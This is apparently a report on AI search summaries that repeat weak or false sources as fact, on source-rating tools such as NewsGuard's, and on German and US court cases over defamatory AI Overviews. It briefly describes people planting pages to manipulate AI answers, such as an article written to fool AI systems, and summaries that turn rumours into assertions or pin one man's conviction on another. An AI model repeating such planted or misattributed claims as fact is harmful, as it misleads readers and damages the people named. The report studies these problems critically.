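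A name may not be enough if the reader doesn't know what the source stands to gain. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Claim-Gated Source-Risk Auditing for Generative Search*, propose a check for this, with four questions about each source:

- Does the source have a relationship with the subject, such as ownership or sponsorship?
- Does the answer adopt the source's claim?
- Would the relationship change how a reader interprets the claim?
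- Does the answer disclose the relationship?

The answer has left out something important if the first three replies are yes and the fourth is no. For example, it might recommend a heater based on a review whose writer earns a commission on each sale. If the available evidence can't settle one of the questions, the case is left undecided, so a source with no visible sponsor doesn't automatically count as independent. Zhou and colleagues have shown that their program applies these rules correctly to invented records, but they haven't yet tested whether people or models can answer the four questions reliably for real pages.

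Links for individual claims are already common, including in Google's AI Overviews. They let careful readers see which page supplied a sentence, and they let researchers measure how well the sources support the claims. They may only reassure other readers a little, as in Li and Aral's experiment.

There is better evidence for marking doubtful claims. In Li and Aral's experiment, warnings lowered trust, and in the one by Spatharioti and colleagues, they helped people catch mistakes. X's community note about the fake airport video corrected most of Grok's answers. But a label can make a settled matter look open, as when chatbots presented Pravda's claims as one side of "conflicting reports". "One forum post claims this, and a laboratory test found no leak" is more useful than "sources disagree" because it shows what evidence supports each side.

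### Rules against manipulation

On 15 May 2026, Google changed the definition of spam in its rules for website owners to include "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search". According to Search Engine Land's *Google confirms spam policies apply to AI Overviews and AI Mode*, Google may take action against sites that use spam tactics to get a brand into AI answers. These sites can drop in the rankings or disappear from results. Google finds them with automated systems and human reviewers, and anyone can report a site.

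The change added no new rules, according to PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026), so any improvement has to come from enforcement. Several existing rules fit the cases in this report fairly well. One prohibits mass-producing pages that add little value, with or without AI. Another covers articles that outsiders place on an established site mainly to benefit from its ranking. In the European Economic Area, Google doesn't impose its usual penalties for breaking the second rule, though it may rank the offending section separately from the rest of the site.

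These rules mostly concern techniques and the intention to manipulate, so they are hard to apply to a single false page. Thomas Germain wrote his hot-dog article to fool AI systems, so it seems to fall under the new wording. But he told everyone what he had done, whereas a company that puts its own product first on a list can say it sincerely thinks the product is best. And vanman_dave wasn't trying to manipulate anything.

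Companies also correct individual answers after publicity, as Google apparently did with the glue advice. These corrections can be fast, but they may not fix similar errors, such as Germain's invented police officers. People whose cases aren't publicized by a journalist may wait much longer for a correction.

### NewsGuard's ratings in ChatGPT and Gemini

On 12 May 2026, NewsGuard (2026) announced an upgrade to its browser extension, which now adds a reliability score beside each source that ChatGPT and Gemini cite. NewsGuard wrote that its ratings "Now Appear in ChatGPT and Gemini Responses", but OpenAI and Google had not adopted them. Only people who install the extension see the scores, and it costs $4.95 a month after a free two-week trial.

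In NewsGuard's example, ChatGPT cites the Russian state news agency TASS in an answer about Ukrainian border crossings. The extension shows the agency's score of 15 out of 100 and advises the reader to "proceed with maximum caution". The score appears next to the finished answer, so it doesn't affect which pages the chatbot retrieves or how it words the claim.

This gives subscribers some of the information that laundering removes, without requiring a click. But people who pay for a source-rating service are probably already more careful than average. The scores also rate whole domains rather than individual stories, so the false story about Chinese cargo planes would have appeared beside high scores.

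NewsGuard has also launched a chatbot that uses only publishers the company considers reliable. NewsGuard puts their number at about 12,000 and, Pew Research Center notes, says it will share revenue with them. Pew also reports that only 24% of Americans who get news from chatbots find it easy to tell what is true, so there may well be demand for such a service. Restricting the sources protects well against a hoax on a personal website, but it also excludes sources such as a forum where owners of an unusual heater share their experience.

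### Who should rate the sources?

A rating that only subscribers see affects few people, but if Google used the same rating to choose sources for AI Overviews, it could determine what billions of people read. Its producer would then have great influence over which publishers reach the public. American officials already accuse NewsGuard of abusing a smaller influence over advertising.

In November 2024, Brendan Carr, who chairs the Federal Communications Commission, accused NewsGuard of belonging to a "censorship cartel", according to U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings*. Andrew Ferguson, now chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), wrote that NewsGuard had led advertising boycotts against conservative and independent media, and claimed that it "seems to give a free pass" to major left-leaning outlets. In May 2025 the FTC demanded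 a wide range of NewsGuard's records. It later approved an advertising merger on terms that effectively stopped the merged company from using NewsGuard's services.

NewsGuard replies that its criteria are transparent and apolitical, and that outlets across the political spectrum have complained about low scores. It sued the FTC in February 2026, and in its complaint it quotes a Supreme Court opinion that government has no business deciding "what counts as the right balance of private expression" (NewsGuard, 2026).

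The FTC denies punishing anyone for their opinions. In *Order Denying Petition to Quash Civil Investigative Demand*, Ferguson argues that NewsGuard was one of 17 organizations still facing such demands in an investigation of whether advertisers and agencies had illegally agreed to withhold money from certain publishers. The FTC dropped its demand to NewsGuard in April 2026 after settling with three advertising companies. NewsGuard is still fighting the terms of the Omnicom-IPG merger. Its lawyer argued the case before appeals judges in October, according to MediaPost's *NewsGuard Presses To Block FTC Omnicom-IPG Merger Condition* (2026). Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders* reports that the judges questioned how the FTC had harmed the company.

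This legal dispute can't settle whether NewsGuard's ratings are biased. A better test would have people with different politics apply its criteria to the same articles, with the outlets' names removed, and see whether their scores match. Comparing the average scores of conservative and liberal sites wouldn't prove bias or fairness, because one group might correct fewer errors than the other. NewsGuard's audit of partisan sites posing as local news counts slightly in its favor, since it included equal numbers from left and right and reported that chatbots cited the left-leaning ones more.

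The FTC's concern about boycotts also doesn't apply well to the browser extension, because a reader who installs it isn't coordinating with anybody. Under the 2026 settlement, the three advertising companies can still consider journalistic standards if an advertiser explicitly asks them to. Letting users of AI systems choose who rates sources, or turn ratings off, would answer much of the political objection to ratings in those systems, but the people most in need of a warning could switch it off.

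Small and new outlets have a different complaint, which is that they often have no rating. NewsGuard says its more than 35,000 rated sources account for over 95% of online engagement. The remaining sites are far more numerous but have few readers each, and a new local newspaper will usually start out as one of them. An AI system that excludes unrated sites would therefore shut out the newspaper, while one that admits them would also let in a hoax published yesterday. Giving unrated sources a p of 0.5, and so a weight of zero, would stop them from outvoting an established source, but it wouldn't help in a data void, where there are no other sources to consult.

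NewsGuard's criteria don't require a newspaper to be large, since a two-person paper can correct its errors and disclose its owners as well as a large one can. Without such criteria, language models may put small newspapers at a greater disadvantage. In the experiment by Schuster and colleagues, all the models favored newspapers with larger circulations. The researchers think that trust in institutions is generally good, but they warn that special interests can capture an institution and that marginalized people are sometimes more credible than the official account. They conclude that no single ranking of sources is right for every question.

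### What fact-checkers and readers can do

Outsiders can change which sources an AI system finds, though not how it weighs them. Wack's research and Full Fact's before-and-after tests suggest that a fact-check is most valuable where reliable pages are scarce.

The wording of such a page probably matters too. A fact-checker should state the question plainly near the top, given what Wan and colleagues found about opening lines, and should put the correction in the same sentence as the claim, in case a retrieval system passes along only an extract. For example, "The Brisk 2 does not leak carbon monoxide on low, according to a laboratory test" is still accurate on its own. A paragraph that repeats the rumor at length and rejects it only at the end could become another source for the rumor, as articles mocking the glue advice did.

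The easiest precaution for readers is to ask "Does the Brisk 2 leak?" instead of "Why does the Brisk 2 leak?" It also makes sense to treat a search summary as provisional. NPR concluded from its test that summaries may warrant more caution than chatbots, depending on the product, so it is worth asking a chatbot important questions too.

Mike Caulfield advises having the chatbot go over its evidence again, which fits the finding that models often judge sources better when asked directly about credibility. The woman with the van could ask who first reported the leak, whether the other pages got it from there, and whether anyone has tested the heater. A system that still has the forum thread in its context should be able to tell her about vanman_dave's friend at the dealer.

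The second answer can also be wrong, and asking "are you sure?" may only produce a different guess. Asking for the original source is better because the reader can check the reply. If the chatbot names a laboratory, she can look for the laboratory's report. If it can find only one forum post from 2022, she knows the evidence for the warning is weak, and she can buy an alarm while she looks for something better.

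## Who is legally responsible for a false AI summary?

A search summary resembles both a newspaper article, which the newspaper is responsible for, and a list of links to pages that the search engine usually isn't responsible for. If judges regard the summary as the company's own statement, anyone it defames can sue the company. If they regard it as a pointer to other people's pages, the company can often escape liability by removing the summary after a complaint, and in the United States it may not even have to do that.

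The distinction matters most for laundering. When a model fabricates an accusation, the company has no other author to blame, but when the accusation comes from a web page, the company can argue that it only helped people find it. Suppose the Brisk 2 is sound and its manufacturer loses sales because of the summary. The manufacturer could try to sue vanman_dave if it could identify him, but he wrote "no idea if true lol", and a court might not find his post unlawful. The damaging claim appeared as fact only in the summary, so perhaps nobody is responsible for it if the search company isn't.

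### A shop mistaken for a scam

In January 2026, Google's autocomplete suggested adding "Betrugsmasche", German for "scam", to the name of an online book and magazine shop. The AI Overview for that search began with "Yes". It contained the claims that the shop was known for dubious business practices and lured customers into subscriptions without their knowledge, along with advice not to pay unjustified bills. Six days later, another version included a new claim about unexpected invoices for "premium gold packages" after phone calls.

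Both versions cited a law firm's warning about a different business. The warning didn't mention the shop, and none of the linked pages connected the two businesses. Google's system had apparently treated unrelated companies as one.

Lawyers for the shop's owner, a Munich publishing group with 12 imprints, complained to Google on 2 February. Google replied that it couldn't deal with complaints sent to the address they had used and referred them to an online form. Three weeks later, it asked for more information. Meanwhile, newer versions of the summary included a warning not to confuse the shop with the dubious business.

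The group and one of its publishing companies asked a Munich regional court for an injunction, and on 28 May the court granted most of what they wanted (LG München I, 2026). *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) explains that German law distinguishes between direct "interferers", who commit a violation, and indirect ones, who contribute to somebody else's. A search engine that is an indirect interferer has to act only after someone notifies it of an obvious violation.

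Google argued that it was at most an indirect interferer, because it had automatically displayed other people's information. It said the links made this clear and that users know not to trust AI blindly. The court disagreed, because the AI Overview was a newly worded answer with its own headings and advice, and it included claims that no linked page contained. The court attributed the text to Google because Google alone controls the algorithms.

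Germany's highest civil court had earlier ruled that search engines have no general duty to check pages, because the internet would be unusable without search engines and their operators have no contact with the people who write the pages. The Munich judges found that neither reason applies to AI Overviews. People can still find their way around the internet with ordinary links, and Google can compare a summary with its source pages without contacting anyone.

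The judges also ruled that the links did not excuse Google. German courts already hold publishers responsible for a front-page headline that makes sense alone, even if the article inside would correct it. The judges applied the same principle to the summary, which gave readers no reason to check it. They added that AI Overviews would be much less useful if everyone had to verify every link. In practice, readers rarely open the links.

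The order forbids Google from repeating eight accusations against the group, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation, and the court refused to limit the ban to Germany. Google must pay 80% of the court costs. The publishers lost on two points, including a statement that they worked with a debt-collection agency, which the judges did not consider damaging enough to make Google prove it. The court awarded no damages because this was a preliminary injunction.

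The court accepted that Google can in principle rely on freedom of expression, but gave that freedom less weight here because an algorithm rather than a person formed the opinion, and because the opinion rested on false facts. Security Management overstates the ruling when it reports that the court denied AI statements any free speech protection.

Google said it would appeal. Xpert.Digital's *When AI commits character assassination* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the case concerned "specific and narrowly defined errors", not the way AI Overviews work in general. The errors in this summary were specific, but AI systems often confuse one name with another. Grokipedia made the same mistake when it wrongly attributed a baseball career to Bill Adair.

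### When somebody else made the accusation first

Much of the Munich case concerned a link that Google's system had invented between companies. But Google defended some of the accusations by pointing to customers' complaints on review sites and forums about paying for subscriptions they never received, unjustified payment demands and poor customer service. Those accusations were much closer to laundering, because real people had published something like them.

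Google lost on these claims too. Under German law, whoever makes a seriously damaging factual claim generally has to show that it is true. The judges held that a few reviews by unknown users weren't enough proof, and Google hadn't shown that it or its AI had checked them. They also held that Google had made the accusations its own by writing new sentences based on the reviews.

This part of the judgment comes closest to making a company responsible for laundering, but its scope is arguable. The judges noted that the reviews did not contain the accusations in those exact words. A court might therefore treat a featured snippet differently if it copied one review word for word, even though a reader could come away with the same false belief.

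Four days later, a Berlin regional court reached a different result in a trademark case (SKW Schwarz, *KI Flash*, 2026). A perfume company had sued because Google's AI Overviews named cheaper imitations of its scents and linked to the sellers. The court held that Google had not used the trademarks in its own commercial communication. The summaries largely matched the ordinary search results, and every statement linked to the result it came from. Trademark law and defamation law apply different tests, so both rulings can be right.

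A company that read them together might conclude that the safest summary stays close to its sources. That would discourage fabrication but could do little to stop summaries from making weak sources sound credible, since a summary can repeat an accusation closely and still leave out that an anonymous customer made it. The Munich court's treatment of the reviews is a better rule for that problem because it takes into account what the company did to check the claim.

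### A doctor with another man's conviction

A court in Aachen issued the second defamation ruling against Google. According to Pfitzer's *Google haftet für den KI-Modus* (2026), a colleague told a doctor on 28 August that Google's AI Mode was giving false information about him. A search for his name and the German word for suspension from duties produced a detailed answer about a suspension, a criminal conviction and several employment lawsuits, all of which concerned a different former university professor.

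The doctor wrote to Google that day, explaining the mistake. Google replied that it would take no action, and it kept to that position after a lawyer's letter on 15 September. On 24 September, the Aachen regional court prohibited the three versions of the text that he had complained about. It adopted the Munich court's reasoning that AI search produces new statements which the operator can check against its sources.

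The judges added that Google could easily have checked the statements by putting the doctor's objections to its own AI, which they wrote would have concluded that the statements were false. That may be true in this case, and it fits the evidence that models often judge a source better when asked to. But relying on this check in general is risky, because a model that accepts objections too readily would also delete true statements whenever their subject objected. Comparing the answer with the cited pages is a better check for mistaken identity.

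These are preliminary decisions by regional courts, and other German courts don't have to follow them. Vetrugno lists related rulings from Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm, and notes that the Hamm court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice. That appeal could produce a more authoritative answer, though the Hamm case rests on unfair-competition law, not defamation.

### Why the United States may decide differently

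Under American law, someone who repeats a defamatory claim can be as liable as the person who first made it, even if they name the source. But Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, makes a large exception for online services such as search engines. Courts can't treat them as the publisher or speaker of information provided by "another information content provider". An information content provider is anyone responsible, even in part, for creating or developing the information.

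Section 230 protects online services from liability for content provided by someone else, so it probably doesn't protect an AI company when its system fabricates an accusation. During a 2023 Supreme Court hearing, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI-generated text can go beyond selecting or digesting other people's content and so lose protection. His remark has no legal force, and the Court decided the case without ruling on Section 230.

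Responsibility is harder to determine when an AI summary makes a claim from a weak source sound authoritative, because another person provided some of the information. In a 2008 decision about the housing site Roommates.com, a federal appeals court said a website can correct a user's spelling or shorten a message without losing immunity. But if it deletes the "not" from a message that somebody "did not steal the artwork", it loses immunity because it helped create the libel.

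Deleting "no idea if true lol" falls between these examples. It leaves the subject of the sentence unchanged but turns a rumour into an assertion of fact, which could be what makes the sentence defamatory. Google could reply that summaries are meant to shorten, and that the accusation was already in the post. In 2003, the same appeals court had ruled that selecting and lightly editing someone else's email did not by itself remove immunity. Neither case involved AI, but people harmed by laundering can make a respectable argument from the "not" example.

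The best-known American suits don't test that argument well because they are mainly about fabrication or mistaken identity. Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, sued Google in 2025 over an AI Overview that allegedly stated, falsely, that the state's attorney general was suing the company. The company alleges that the cited pages didn't support the claim and that customers cancelled contracts because of it. The conservative activist Robby Starbuck sued Google in October 2025, alleging that its models had falsely connected him with serious crimes and cited sources that didn't exist. By the end of 2025, neither suit had produced a ruling on whether Google was liable.

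Even without Section 230, a plaintiff in the United States normally has to prove fault. A private person must usually show at least carelessness. A public figure must show that the defendant knew the claim was false or seriously doubted it, which is difficult when a program wrote the sentence and no employee read it. The German publishers didn't have to prove fault because they were seeking a court order to stop, rather than damages.

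Warnings about AI errors may also carry more legal weight in America than in Germany. In 2023, ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. Walters sued OpenAI, and a Georgia court ruled against him in May 2025, partly because ChatGPT carried warnings about errors and the journalist hadn't believed the claim. The Munich judges considered how an ordinary reader would understand the summary, and gave little weight to a general awareness that AI makes mistakes.

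### False claims that nobody can sue over

The Munich publishers could sue because the summary named them. The claim that people should eat rocks and the report of an imaginary eye disease don't harm anyone's reputation. The manufacturer of the Brisk 2 could sue over a false report of a leak, but would have no reason to complain if a summary wrongly called a leaking heater safe. Someone injured by the gas might have a claim, but she would have to show that she relied on the summary and that it caused her injury.

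Competition law may help in a few of these cases. Plastic surgeons sued Google in Frankfurt over an AI Overview that was about penis enlargement rather than about them. According to PPC Land's *German court dismisses surgeons AI Overview lawsuit*, the court dismissed their application in September 2025 because the text was not false when read as a whole. But the judges thought that an objectively wrong AI Overview could amount to unfair obstruction by a dominant company, though only a business that stood to lose from it could make that claim.

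Regulators can act without an identified victim. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest search engines to explain how they rank results and to assess and reduce the risks they create, as Meyer and Rempe (2025) note. The European Commission put Google Search in this category in 2023. The risks include harm to public health and elections, so a pattern of bad medical summaries could in principle concern the Commission even if no single summary defamed anyone. The Commission's 2024 guidelines on elections recommend basing AI-generated information on reliable sources where possible and warning users about errors. The guidelines aren't binding, and the DSA doesn't require each summary to be true.

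The DSA also contains protections for companies that store other people's material, but the Munich court held that Google couldn't use them for its own statements. The court found the EU's AI Act of little help to the publishers, because the Act would at most have let them complain to a regulator.

Britain's Online Safety Act covers search services too, and its regulator, Ofcom, stated in 2024 that this includes AI tools that search several websites or databases. The Act's main duties concern illegal material and material harmful to children, so a false but lawful answer about a heater would normally fall outside them. In October 2025, Britain's competition authority gained additional powers over Google's search business, including AI Overviews and AI Mode, but those powers address market dominance and do not create a general duty of accuracy.

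### Would liability remove useful answers?

At the Munich hearing, Google argued that liability would make AI in search impossible. The court replied that Google had offered nothing to support this. The argument deserves more attention, because a search company earns little from a useful answer but could pay a lot for a defamatory one. Suppose each summary about a small business earns two cents, and one in a million leads to a legal bill of $50,000. Legal costs then average five cents per summary, so the company loses money and has a reason to stop producing them, even if nearly all are accurate. Readers would no longer see false warnings about honest publishers, but they would also lose accurate warnings about dishonest builders.

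People would still have the links without a summary, and they might be no worse informed, because links did better than search summaries in NPR's propaganda test. Chatbots did better than both, so people would lose more if companies withheld chatbot answers. A company could also withhold summaries only for searches that combine a name with an accusation, such as the one in Munich.

Requiring companies to act only after a complaint would further reduce their legal risk. The Munich court left open whether Google would have had to check the summary without a complaint, because the publishers had already made one. The Aachen doctor had complained twice, so neither case shows that Google would be liable for an error that nobody had reported. But a rule based on complaints doesn't help people who never learn what AI answers say about them, and those answers can change with every search. Dishonest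 businesses could also use complaints to get accurate warnings removed, since deleting a summary is cheaper than investigating the complaint.

Schneier on Security's *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (2026) argues for liability by comparing the rewriting in AI Overviews to a newspaper's editorial judgment. It also cites Air Canada's failed argument that it wasn't responsible for a discount its chatbot had promised because the chatbot was a separate legal entity. The airline is an easier case because its chatbot was describing the airline's own prices, which the company knew, while Google can't know whether every shop in Germany treats its customers honestly.

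Google can know what its sources contain, though, and the German rulings require little more than that. Checking the law firm's article would have shown that it was about another business. Google could also have written that several anonymous customers had complained in reviews about missing deliveries, without calling the shop a known scam. Naming the source this way wouldn't guarantee immunity, since repeating an accusation can be defamatory, but it would warn readers and show them how little evidence there was.
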